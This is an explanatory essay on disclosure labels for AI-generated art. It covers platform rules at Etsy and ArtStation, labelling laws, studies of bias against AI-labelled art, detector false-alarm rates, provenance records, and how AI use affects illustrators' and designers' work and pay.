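Buyers also want to know when AI was used. Morton (2026), in *Etsy Bans AI-Generated Patterns, Tightens Listing Photo Rules*, reports that many active buyers told Etsy, the online craft marketplace, that they couldn't tell which items involved AI. Etsy counts this among the top three reasons people don't shop there more often. These buyers may avoid handmade and generated work alike, so Etsy and its honest sellers both lose sales.

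### What a label should cover

Most people would expect a label on a picture generated entirely from a prompt, but deciding which AI edits need one is harder. Adobe Stock doesn't require a label when a seller has only used AI to remove a distracting object from a photograph, but does when the seller has used it to generate something new, such as a person. This distinction is sensible because photographers removed litter and lamp posts long before generative AI existed, and weren't expected to disclose it.

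Disclosure is harder still to judge for early sketches. If an illustrator generates ten compositions, picks one and paints it from scratch, the arrangement came from the generator even though the illustrator painted everything in the finished file. A customer who wants a poster for the kitchen may not care, but an art director who saw the picture in a portfolio would conclude that the illustrator is good at composition, and could hire the wrong person. What an artist ought to disclose therefore depends partly on what the viewer would otherwise wrongly believe.

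A label on a picture also doesn't show what the generator was trained on. Someone who objects to scraping would want to know whether the artist used a generator trained on licensed work, and few artists could answer in detail because the companies publish so little. Only the companies can supply that information, and most of Lovato and colleagues' respondents wanted them to.

Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that Spotify's "AI Persona" badge concerns the artist's public identity, not how the music was made. Identity is easier to determine than AI use, but a real person who generates every song would get no badge. An art director would learn very little from an equivalent rule for pictures.

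### ArtStation's new rules

ArtStation changed its rules after Epic Games sold it in August 2026 to KitBash, a company that runs platforms for 3D art. *ArtStation Has New Owners* (Plunkett, 2026) describes the new management's first statement, "ArtStation Should Put Artists First", published at the start of September.

Much of the statement concerned scraping. Artists previously had to switch on ArtStation's NoAI tag, which marks a picture as not to be used for AI training. The site now applies the tag to all new and existing projects, so artists who are willing to have their work used must switch it off. 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* reports that the site is also working with Cloudflare to block known AI scrapers but still allow ordinary search engines, so that studios can find portfolios. ArtStation admitted that no measure can make public artwork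 impossible to scrape. Plunkett found that professional artists' reactions mostly fell between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late", since scrapers had been able to copy the site for years.

The statement also conceded that the CreatedWithAI label and the filters that relied on it had not stopped generated images from crowding out other work. Under Epic, ArtStation's *AI Filters* had encouraged members to be open about their tools on the grounds that openness builds trust, and visitors who wanted to hide AI work had to choose that option from a menu.

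On 9 November the site began requiring anyone publishing a picture to declare it primarily generative AI, a mixture, or entirely non-generative, according to Creative Bloq's *Is ArtStation's new AI art policy good enough?* A filter hides declared AI work by default. Members can also report pictures they suspect are undeclared AI, and visitors choose how much weight those reports carry. "Strict" hides a picture after a few reports, "Balanced" after a moderate number, and "Loose" only when the evidence from users is strongest.

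ArtStation has not banned AI art. Foley (2026) notes in *ArtStation is taking action against AI art* that some artists think a ban would be simpler, as others did in 2022. Someone would still have to decide which pictures broke the ban, and mistakes would have more serious consequences. 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback* reports that the organisers of Dragon Con, another fan convention, called the police to escort a vendor out.

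### Etsy's new rules

Etsy classes a picture generated from a seller's own prompt as "designed by" the seller, and requires the seller to disclose the use of AI in the listing's description. On 22 October 2026 it tightened its rules to require sellers to prompt, select and contribute creatively to each item individually, which excludes shops that list thousands of pictures automatically. Etsy has not said how much human involvement is enough.

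It also banned AI-generated knitting patterns, recipes and other instructions, even if the seller discloses using AI. Morton explains that the company did this because buyers may not notice a faulty pattern until they have spent time and yarn on it. Buyers can judge a picture by looking at it, but an AI label on a pattern wouldn't help them much because it doesn't show whether the pattern works.

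Most listings must now include at least one unedited photograph of the real item. Sellers may not crop, straighten or brighten it, so the rule also burdens people who have never used AI. The photograph is good evidence that a crocheted rabbit exists, but it is no evidence of who designed a printed poster, since a generated poster can be photographed just as well as a drawn one.

Sataua (2026), in *AI is just the newest threat to Etsy’s handmade promise*, describes how resold and mass-produced goods had weakened that promise before image generators arrived. AI labels would not necessarily identify such goods, since a factory-made mug can truthfully go without one.

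In November 2026, Itch.io, a smaller site where independent developers sell games, also added a filter based on developers' AI disclosures (Washenko, 2026, *Itch.io adds a filter for games with gen AI disclosures*).

### What the law requires

Several governments now require AI labels. According to Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026), rules took effect in China on 1 September 2025, in South Korea on 22 January 2026, in India on 20 February, and in the European Union and California on 2 August.

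These laws help illustrators less than one might expect. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make generators to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made, except when the AI only assists with standard editing. People who publish a deepfake, a realistic picture that could pass for a genuine record of something, must disclose that it was made with AI. An artist who sells an AI-generated dragon probably does not have to disclose this, because nobody will mistake the picture for a photograph of a real event.

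Indicator, a publication about online deception, notes that regulators have focused on the makers of image generators rather than the platforms where the images circulate. China is an exception and requires platforms to review and label AI content themselves.

### How a label changes what people see

Artists who use AI fear that an AI label will put people off, and experiments suggest that they are right. Researchers separate the effect of the label from that of the picture by showing the same picture under different labels. In *Where does the bias begin?* (2026), 65 people rated pairs of paintings, one labelled as human work and the other as AI work. All the paintings were AI-generated, and the researchers swapped the labels between groups so that each painting appeared equally often under both. A study of this size and design can reliably detect a difference in liking of about 0.35 standard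 deviations or more.

*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023) reports an earlier experiment that found a larger difference. In it, 119 people rated 28 images on qualities such as colour, complexity and skill. Each person saw a random half of the images labelled as AI-made and the rest labelled as human-made. Images with the AI label scored 0.18 points lower on average, an effect size of 0.51.

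That effect size compares the average gap with how much the gap varied from person to person. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about 70 per cent of participants rated the AI-labelled images lower and 30 per cent rated them higher. The bias was therefore common, though modest in points. It was largest when people judged how expensive an image looked (0.45 points) and was also clear for skill (0.30 points).

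People's beliefs about the work behind a picture may explain some of this. In a study by Chamberlain and colleagues, described in *Humans versus AI*, participants judged AI art less harshly after watching robots physically produce it. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (2025) lists as an open question whether information about time and effort would also soften people's judgements. If it did, a label describing how someone made a picture would lead to less harsh judgements than one reading only "AI".

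Not all of the effect is prejudice. Someone may reasonably pay more for a hand-knitted jumper than for an identical machine-made one because they care how it was made. Etsy's chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, has defended allowing AI on the site by comparing it to a knitting loom. The comparison equally supports telling buyers which items were made with AI.

### How well people can tell

Without labels, people are poor at telling AI-generated pictures from human work. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in 2024. In the test, 11,123 people saw 24 human works, from Renaissance panels to digital illustration, and 26 AI-generated pictures. The median respondent classified 30 of the 50 correctly (60 per cent). Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in ten.

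The test was harder than everyday browsing in one respect, because people who make AI art submitted the AI pictures and presumably chose good ones. But generators have improved since 2024. Other studies had similar results. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* (2024) found that participants could not reliably tell AI images from human ones, and that even highly empathetic people did no better than chance.

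People are also more likely to judge a picture human-made if it is their favourite. Respondents to the blog's test judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made 54.6 per cent of the time. This happened with all 50 pictures, both human-made and AI-generated. Among those most hostile to AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI-generated favourite, compared with 60 per cent of its warmest supporters, but in every group at least a third of respondents chose an AI-generated favourite and believed that a person had made it.

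The test can't show whether people like a picture because they think it is human or think it is human because they like it. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment on poetry, where 230 people rated each poem before guessing who had written it. Either way, the result is a problem for a site that relies on its members to spot AI, because they will tend to overlook AI pictures they admire and suspect human ones they don't.

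### What a false-alarm rate means

Software might detect AI images better than people do, but even an accurate detector will wrongly flag many artists' work if most submissions are human. Suppose, for illustration, that a site receives 10,000 pictures, 20 per cent of them AI-made, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the AI pictures but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the human ones. It would flag 1,800 AI pictures and 400 human ones.

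The site has 2,000 AI pictures, and the detector flags 1,800 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the 8,000 human pictures, which is 400. Of the 2,200 flagged pictures, 400 are human, or 18 per cent. In general, the human share of flagged pictures is

H = f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + dp]

where f is the share of human pictures wrongly flagged, d is the share of AI pictures caught, and p is the share of submissions that are AI-made. The same detector does much worse where AI pictures are rare.

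| AI share of submissions | AI pictures flagged | Human pictures flagged | Human share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |

An artists' community that has kept out most AI work would therefore accuse more of its own members than outsiders. An artist who posts 20 pictures a year would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that mistakes one artist's smooth rendering for AI is likely to do so repeatedly. A few artists would then get most of the accusations.

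Human judges would do far worse. If people classified pictures correctly 60 per cent of the time, they would suspect 3,200 of the 8,000 human pictures and 1,200 of the 2,000 AI ones, so 73 per cent of the suspected pictures would be human. ArtStation's system should do better than this, because members choose what to report and the filter needs several reports. But several people can make the same mistake. Chen and colleagues note that viewers associate abstract styles with machines, so an abstract painter might collect a few mistaken reports and be hidden from everyone who uses the "Strict" setting.

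### The price of honesty and of proof

A filter that hides declared AI work rewards people who don't declare it. An artist who admits to generating a background risks losing viewers, while someone who generates the whole picture and says nothing stays visible until enough people complain. When Adobe Stock began testing a filter that hid AI images, one seller of such images wrote in *Attention starting today Adobe Stock hides AI images for customers by default* that the feature made sense but was risky for sales. Disclosure rules work only if lying has worse consequences than telling the truth, which requires a reasonable chance of catching people who lie.

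Crude labels make this worse. If the only choice is "AI" or "not AI", a painter who generated one cloud must use the same label as someone who generated a whole image from a one-sentence prompt. ArtStation's "mixed" category is an improvement, and visitors can choose to see mixed work. But it still groups that painter with someone who generated a portrait and repainted the hands.

Strict enforcement can hurt people who never used AI. EcomCrew's *Etsy Calls Itself Human-Centered*, a post on a trade blog for online sellers, says that Etsy removed more than 17,000 listings in early 2025 for breaking its AI disclosure rules, and that some sellers reported losing original handmade designs. The sellers' accounts don't show how many removals were mistakes, but some mistakes are likely at that scale.

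Some artists told Jiang and colleagues that fear of such mistakes has led them to record themselves working. Others are changing how they paint. The illustrator David Revoy describes in *My brushstrokes against AI-art* how he resists the urge to smooth his strokes so that they can serve as a "human signature". Dean (2026) reports in *AI art is making artists embrace something digital art spent years avoiding* that digital artists more widely are bringing back flaws. Visible strokes may reassure viewers, but they are weak proof because a generator can imitate them too. It also seems a pity if painters who like a polished finish have to give it up to avoid suspicion.

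### Provenance records and certificates

Another approach is to attach evidence to the picture itself. The C2PA standard lets a camera or program add a signed record of how a file was made and edited. The signature is calculated from the file, so it no longer matches if someone later alters the picture or the record. Google's SynthID hides a pattern in generated pictures that Google's software can detect. IPTC, an older standard for photo information, includes a field for stating that a picture came from AI.

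A valid C2PA record is good evidence that a certain program saved a certain file and that nobody has changed it since. A missing record proves nothing, because older programs don't add one and screenshots don't preserve it. An AI watermark is strong evidence that a particular generator was involved, but its absence may only mean that a different generator made the picture. According to Indicator, detection is especially difficult when people are trying to avoid a label.

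An accurate record can also be misleading. Someone could photograph a generated picture on a screen, and the camera would correctly record a photograph. Someone could also copy an AI image by hand in a painting program that logs every stroke. People already pay artists for something similar, which TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* (2026) calls "human washing". A recording of such a job would show a real person painting, but not that a generator had supplied the composition.

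A "human-made" certificate has the same limits and is only as reliable as the check behind it. If the artist just signs a statement, the certificate adds little to the artist's word. An inspector who examines a picture's layered files and early sketches has much better evidence, but only about that picture. Watching an artist draw for an hour shows that the artist can draw, which may be what an art director most wants to know, but it doesn't show that the artist drew everything in the portfolio.

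Human work is easier to prove in a commission, because the client knows who the illustrator is. The two can agree in the contract which uses of AI are acceptable, and the client can ask to see sketches along the way and hold the illustrator to the agreement if a generator turns out to have done the work. A stranger who finds the same illustration on a marketplace can rely only on the label and the seller's word.

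## How designers decide which tasks to give to AI

If an illustrator and a client want their contract to state which uses of AI are acceptable, they have to go through the job stage by stage. Many designers already make these decisions informally. They let AI summarise a long brief but not make the final decision, or they use it to generate rough ideas and finish the work themselves. Their reasons vary from task to task, and often have as much to do with quality, enjoyment or job security as with the rights of artists whose work is in the training data.

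### What designers hand over

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 interface designers in Europe and the United States between April and July 2023 for *User Experience Design Professionals’ Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. All of them used ChatGPT regularly, and 13 had tried Midjourney. The designers were happy to give AI repetitive tasks, such as condensing technical documents, filling mock-ups with placeholder text, adapting a layout to different screens and sorting interview notes by keyword. They wanted to talk to clients and users, check test results and make the final decisions themselves.

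Designers kept some tasks because the software did them badly and others because they enjoyed them. One designer had spent hours adjusting Midjourney prompts without getting the picture she had in mind. Another wanted AI programs as "apprentices" that would fill in colours or draw lines while people did the creative parts. Image generators have improved a lot since 2023, so designers who kept drawing only because Midjourney drew badly now have less reason to continue, but those who enjoy drawing still have the same reason to do it.

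By late 2025, designers were giving AI more visual work. Designlab's *AI in UX & Product Design 2026 Survey Report* (2026) covers over 200 interface and product designers from the design school's own community, all but 6 per cent of whom used AI in their design process. The share using it for prototypes and wireframes (plain diagrams of a screen's layout) rose from about 20 per cent to 57.3 per cent in a year. The share producing more variations per project rose from 21.2 per cent to 38.4 per cent. Fewer used it for finished visual design or for making images.

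New software probably explains part of the rise in prototyping. Figma Make, which generates prototypes inside a program that many designers already use, did not exist at the time of the previous survey, and 71.4 per cent of respondents now use it. Designlab trains designers to use AI, so members of its community may be keener on new tools than most designers.

Even so, 56.8 per cent of these designers worried that AI would harm design quality, 48.1 per cent mentioned ethical problems such as bias and copyright, and 49.2 per cent trusted its output only moderately. In a University of Exeter survey, reported in Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity*, 81 per cent of UK designers thought AI dulled creativity. However, respondents were asked whether AI work "often feels homogenised", and that wording rather encourages agreement. The two surveys are consistent,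 because people often use tools whose faults they know.

### Why ethics can lose to a deadline

In *From Fascinated to Scared*, Figoli, Mattioli and Rampino (2025) interviewed 14 professional designers about their regular use of generative AI. They did not ask about emotions, but they collected every passage in which a designer mentioned one and noted its cause. The designers most often felt confident because AI helped with time-consuming tasks, and concerned about what it might do to their jobs. AI's output surprised them and made them mistrustful. Their immediate reactions were fairly evenly split between good and bad, but their lasting feelings were all negative except for confidence.

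Ethics and data security caused these emotions less often than the practical side of the work. That could help explain why designers with ethical doubts keep using AI. They notice the time saved right away, while any harm to an illustrator they don't know is distant and hard to trace. But the interviews exclude designers who had already stopped using AI because of their objections, so they can't show that designers in general care little about ethics.

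Interface designers may also be using AI to design AI. Sinlapanuntakul and Xue (2026), in *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, studied 18 designers doing this and argue that it creates conflicts of values that traditional design work does not. For example, a bias in the tool could end up in the product.

### Different tasks, different objections

When a designer asks a chatbot to summarise research, the most pressing risk is usually exposing the client's confidential documents. One designer whom Li and colleagues interviewed did not know how to stop sensitive information leaking out of ChatGPT. This use does little harm to artists, although someone who objects to training without consent could object on behalf of the writers whose work trained the chatbot.

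Mood boards, collections of pictures that show a client the intended look, are a more awkward case. Nine of the 20 interface designers listed visual inspiration among the tasks AI could do. Designers have long filled mood boards with other people's pictures without paying for them, but a client who loves one of those pictures can hire the person who made it. Generating the pictures removes that chance of work.

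Generated references can also narrow a designer's search for ideas. Participants in the Midjourney design experiment, for example, copied features of the AI images. Creative Boom's *D&AD has a stark message for creatives* (2026) describes a test in which researchers prompted a model with the word "ketchup" and almost always got Heinz. A designer who used those results as references for a new ketchup brand would be starting from its biggest competitor, which would make it harder for the brand to stand out.

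The test comes from a report by D&AD (2026), a non-profit that runs design and advertising awards. The report draws on conversations with 197 creative leaders in 30 countries and an analysis of more than 10,000 award entries. Shutterstock Studios sponsored it, and Shutterstock sells pictures for AI training, so the report's message that AI works best when skilled people use it suits the sponsor. The leaders also manage creative work, and they may see AI's effects on freelancers only indirectly.

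According to Creative Bloq's *Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost* (2026), 27.6 per cent of the award entries declared using AI, more than double the share a year earlier. Of those entries, 56.2 per cent used generative AI, but only 44.7 per cent of the winners among them did. On these figures, an entry that used generative AI was about 37 per cent less likely to win than one that used AI in some other way. Judges may have marked down work they knew was generated, and some entrants probably didn't declare their use of AI, so the gap doesn't prove that generated work was worse.

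### Assistive for one person, substitutive for another

Whether AI use is assistive or substitutive depends on who would otherwise have done the task. Even a small edit can replace a retoucher, so the distinction doesn't simply separate early and minor tasks from the finished picture.

A single use can also be both assistive and substitutive. Suppose an interface designer generates a small picture for an app's welcome screen. The use is assistive for her because she still makes the main decisions about the app, but it is substitutive for the freelance illustrator who used to draw such pictures. A designer who truthfully says that AI only helps with her job may therefore be overlooking its effect on the illustrator's job.

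Designers can avoid this mistake by asking whether anyone would otherwise have been paid for the task and whether they are still making the creative decisions themselves. These questions are fairly easy to answer for a small photo edit and much harder for concept art.

### Why an early sketch can matter

Concept artists draw a film's characters, costumes and places before anyone builds them. Much of their work is exploratory, and audiences never see it on screen, so using AI for it can seem harmless. In August 2026, Chromatic Studio gave a version of this defence after someone asked on Instagram about its costume sketches for *Masters of the Universe*. It said it used AI when this sped up production, but that "the design work is ours".

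Creative Bloq's *The Masters of the Universe AI art controversy* (2026) accepts that AI lets concept artists test more ideas, but points out that studios now publish concept art in portfolios, making-of videos and art books. People buy those books to admire how artists developed a film, so omitting AI's role could mislead them even if the film contains no generated images.

A better reason to care about early sketches, which would apply even if nobody published them, is that they determine what everyone else works on. The visual effects company Industrial Light & Magic (ILM, 2026) interviewed Bimpe Alliu, a concept artist on the same film. Another artist had already designed Snake Mountain, with its giant snake's head, so Alliu's task was to design the landscape around it. If a generator had produced that first design, its output would have shaped Alliu's work and probably the finished film,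 even if people had redrawn every line.

A *Supergirl* video raised the same worry. It showed the director, Craig Gillespie, and the actor Jason Momoa looking at designs for the character Lobo on a laptop. Viewers thought the designs were AI-generated, and the video is now private. Comics Beat stresses that they may not have been, and nobody involved had commented when it reported the dispute. If they were, AI helped a director and an actor work out how a character should look, which is largely what concept artists are paid to do.

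The dispute over *Spider-Man: Brand New Day* shows how hard it can be to establish whether AI was used. Fans noticed taxis and buildings running into each other in a picture in the film's art book. Gizmodo's *‘Spider-Man: Brand New Day’ Is Caught In a Tangled AI Web* quotes a Reddit user who claimed to have laid out the book. The user had heard that freelancers filled in backgrounds with AI, but said the team had kept flagged pictures out of the book or removed them. The odd taxi might have come from an older Photoshop tool that fills a gap with nearby pixels. Nobody has confirmed this account, but it is plausible, and ordinary clean-up can evidently leave marks that viewers mistake for AI generation.

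The same person said that contracts required "wholly original work" and that anyone taking shortcuts was making a personal decision. The rule is reasonable, but it leaves freelancers to take the blame for shortcuts even though the studio sets the deadline.

In June 2026, the director Martin Scorsese appeared in an advertisement for a tool from the AI company Black Forest Labs that makes storyboards, the sketches that plan a film shot by shot. Scorsese has long drawn many of his own storyboards, and he said the tool let him work faster without losing quality. *Art Directors Guild Slams Martin Scorsese for “Turning His Back” on Artists* (Kaye, 2026) reports that the Art Directors Guild, the union that represents storyboard and concept artists, accused him of "turning his back" on the artists who had helped him. The guild also objected that the company had probably trained the tool on scraped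 work. A director who uses the tool for storyboards he would have drawn himself takes little work from anyone, but by advertising it, Scorsese recommended it to directors who would otherwise hire a storyboard artist.

The union's parent organisation, IATSE, has tried to use its contract with the studios to settle who may work with AI. In TheWrap's *These IATSE Artists Are Voting ‘No’ on Their Next Contract*, a union insider said the contract meant that only Art Directors Guild members could use a studio's AI system for concept design. This would keep a trained artist in charge of early designs, but a studio could still hire one artist with a generator where it once hired four.

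### A book cover, stage by stage

An example with invented figures makes the effect on an artist's pay easier to see. Suppose a publisher pays an illustrator $1,200 for a book cover that takes 30 hours by hand, or $40 an hour.

| Stage | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the brief and research | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Mood board | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rough compositions | 6 | 2 | 4 |
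| Final picture | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Clean-up and print files | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Discussions with the publisher | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 15 | 15 |

The rough compositions and the final picture account for 12 of the 15 hours saved. If the illustrator uses AI only for research, the mood board and clean-up, she saves three hours and earns about $44 an hour. Few people object to these uses, but they don't save her much time, so she has a strong financial incentive to use AI for the compositions and the final picture too.

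An illustrator who refuses generative AI would do all six stages by hand, although some refusers might allow a little help with research. One who insists on consent, credit and payment would ask how a generator was trained before deciding which stages to use it for. She could use one trained on properly licensed work at every stage, though she might still draw the final picture herself because she wants to, or because she worries about other illustrators' commissions. She would not use one trained on scraped work, even for the mood board.

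An illustrator who regards AI as one more tool may still have practical reasons not to use it at every stage. One illustrator in the Carnegie Mellon survey had publishing clients who prohibited AI. American copyright may not cover a picture that came mostly from prompts, so a publisher could find it harder to stop others from copying a cover made that way. The stage where AI saves the most time therefore also carries the most legal and commercial risk.

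If the fee stays at $1,200, the illustrator who uses AI at every stage earns $80 an hour for 15 hours of work and keeps the whole saving. If the fee falls to $600, she earns $40 an hour again and the publisher gets the saving. An illustrator who charges $40 an hour would bill $600 for the same 15 hours, so the publisher would get the whole saving without renegotiating.

The D&AD report concludes that clients have received the gain from AI making agencies' work faster, because 70 per cent of agencies haven't changed what they charge. But an agency that charged the same fixed fee for work that took less time would keep the gain itself. The report's conclusion makes sense if agencies bill by time, or if they give clients more work for the same money. The second possibility fits Designlab's finding that more designers are producing extra variations.

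### The adoption bind

An illustrator may expect AI to lower her pay and still have a good reason to use it. In the invented commission, her hourly earnings depend on both the fee and whether she uses AI.

| How she works | Fee stays at $1,200 | Fee falls to $600 |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, 30 hours | $40 | $20 |
| With AI at every stage, 15 hours | $80 | $40 |

At either fee, she earns twice as much per hour with AI. But if most illustrators use AI and publishers learn how quickly illustrators can now produce a cover, the fee is likely to fall. She would then earn $40 an hour, as she did before, and need two commissions to earn what one used to pay. Going back to drawing by hand would cut her pay to $20 an hour, unless she could find clients who pay more for handmade work.

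*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (November 2026) calls this pattern the "adoption bind". Of the 30 Bangladeshi freelancers interviewed between May and August 2025, 21 used generative AI in their work. Thirteen of these users said AI was replacing freelance work, as did three of the nine non-users. The sample is small, but these results don't suggest that people adopt AI because they think it is harmless.

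Most of those who saw AI replacing work expected it to happen to somebody else. Five of the 16 said it threatened beginners or people who didn't update their skills, three said it threatened only basic tasks such as banners and simple logos, and three pointed to other occupations. A web developer, for example, thought AI was very bad for graphic design and writing but said web work was still in demand. Using AI was partly a way to avoid being replaced by it.

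Prices could fall for these people too. Sajjad Hossain, who had moved from graphic design to academic writing, said freelancers he knew had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but people were now charging one, two or three. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template services such as Canva.

Clients can benefit from AI without using it. When Israt Jahan, who does search and social media marketing, asked why clients offered her less for a project, they told her, "I can do this with AI, too." A publisher could say the same to an illustrator who works entirely by hand. She would face a lower fee without saving any time, which is the worst position in the table.

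The interviews support the bind as an explanation but don't prove it. Only three participants directly described pressure on prices, and none said their own use of AI had lowered what they earned. Most participants were students whom the researcher found through personal networks and Facebook groups, and established illustrators with loyal clients may be better able to maintain their fees. A study of prices for the same kind of job over several years would be a better test.

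### From making to checking

Clients may also generate the picture themselves and pay someone to fix it. The graphic designer Lamia Siddiqua, another of the Bangladeshi freelancers, said that many clients now send her an AI-generated idea as the brief, and she has to redo it. Suppose the publisher generates the book cover and offers the illustrator $200 to correct the hands and lettering. If the work takes six hours, she earns about $33 an hour instead of $40. She also has no say in the composition and loses the rest of the commission.

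In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) argues that repairing machine output gradually wears down freelancers' skills. Freelancers learn mainly through paid jobs, and repair work gives them no practice in making things. Clients pay less for corrections because they think almost anyone could do them, and low pay leaves less time for learning. Rajpal expects AI to take over much of the checking too, so that freelancers lose their old craft without gaining a new one.

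Translators went through a similar change as machine translation improved, and many moved from translating texts to correcting machine drafts for lower rates. Correcting a fluent but inaccurate draft can take more care than translating from scratch, so some did harder work for less money. Translators had professional associations that published guidance on rates, which most online freelancers lack.

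Rajpal's paper is a prediction based partly on interviews that are not yet published, and its two main examples are translation and software. Checking pictures may teach more than Rajpal allows. An illustrator who corrects the perspective in 40 generated street scenes gets a good deal of practice at it, but much less at deciding what to put in the street, which is what a client would need her for if generators stopped making perspective errors.

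Beginners face a greater risk because they have no established skill to preserve. Among the designers Li and colleagues interviewed, the experienced ones worried most about this. One asked how juniors would learn their skills if AI took over the tasks they need to practise on. The D&AD report says of layouts, first drafts and mock-ups that "the repetition was the curriculum". In the book-cover example, an assistant might once have assembled the mood board and prepared the print files. Giving those stages to AI saves the illustrator only two hours in total, but an assistant may learn how a cover works by doing them.

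Young people make up a shrinking share of advertising staff. Creative Boom reports that people aged 25 and under make up 11.8 per cent of staff at UK agencies belonging to the IPA, the industry's trade body, down from 17.4 per cent three years ago. In the United States, the share of advertising and public relations jobs held by people aged 20 to 24 fell from 10.5 per cent in 2019 to 6.5 per cent in 2024. It is unclear how much of this decline is due to AI. The American comparison starts three years before the well-known image generators appeared, agencies have also been merging and cutting costs, and only 8 per cent of UK agencies blame AI directly for having fewer staff.

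Rajpal wants clients to pay for corrections according to the expertise involved, and platforms to provide some of the training that employees get at work. D&AD suggests redesigning junior jobs around critique and cultural awareness. That could work if juniors also keep making things, since it is hard to explain why a layout fails without having struggled with a few. An agency could ask a junior to draw three compositions before generating any, then discuss both the drawn and the generated ones with a senior designer. This would use up some of the hours AI saved, and an agency that has already passed the saving on to its clients would have to pay for those hours itself.
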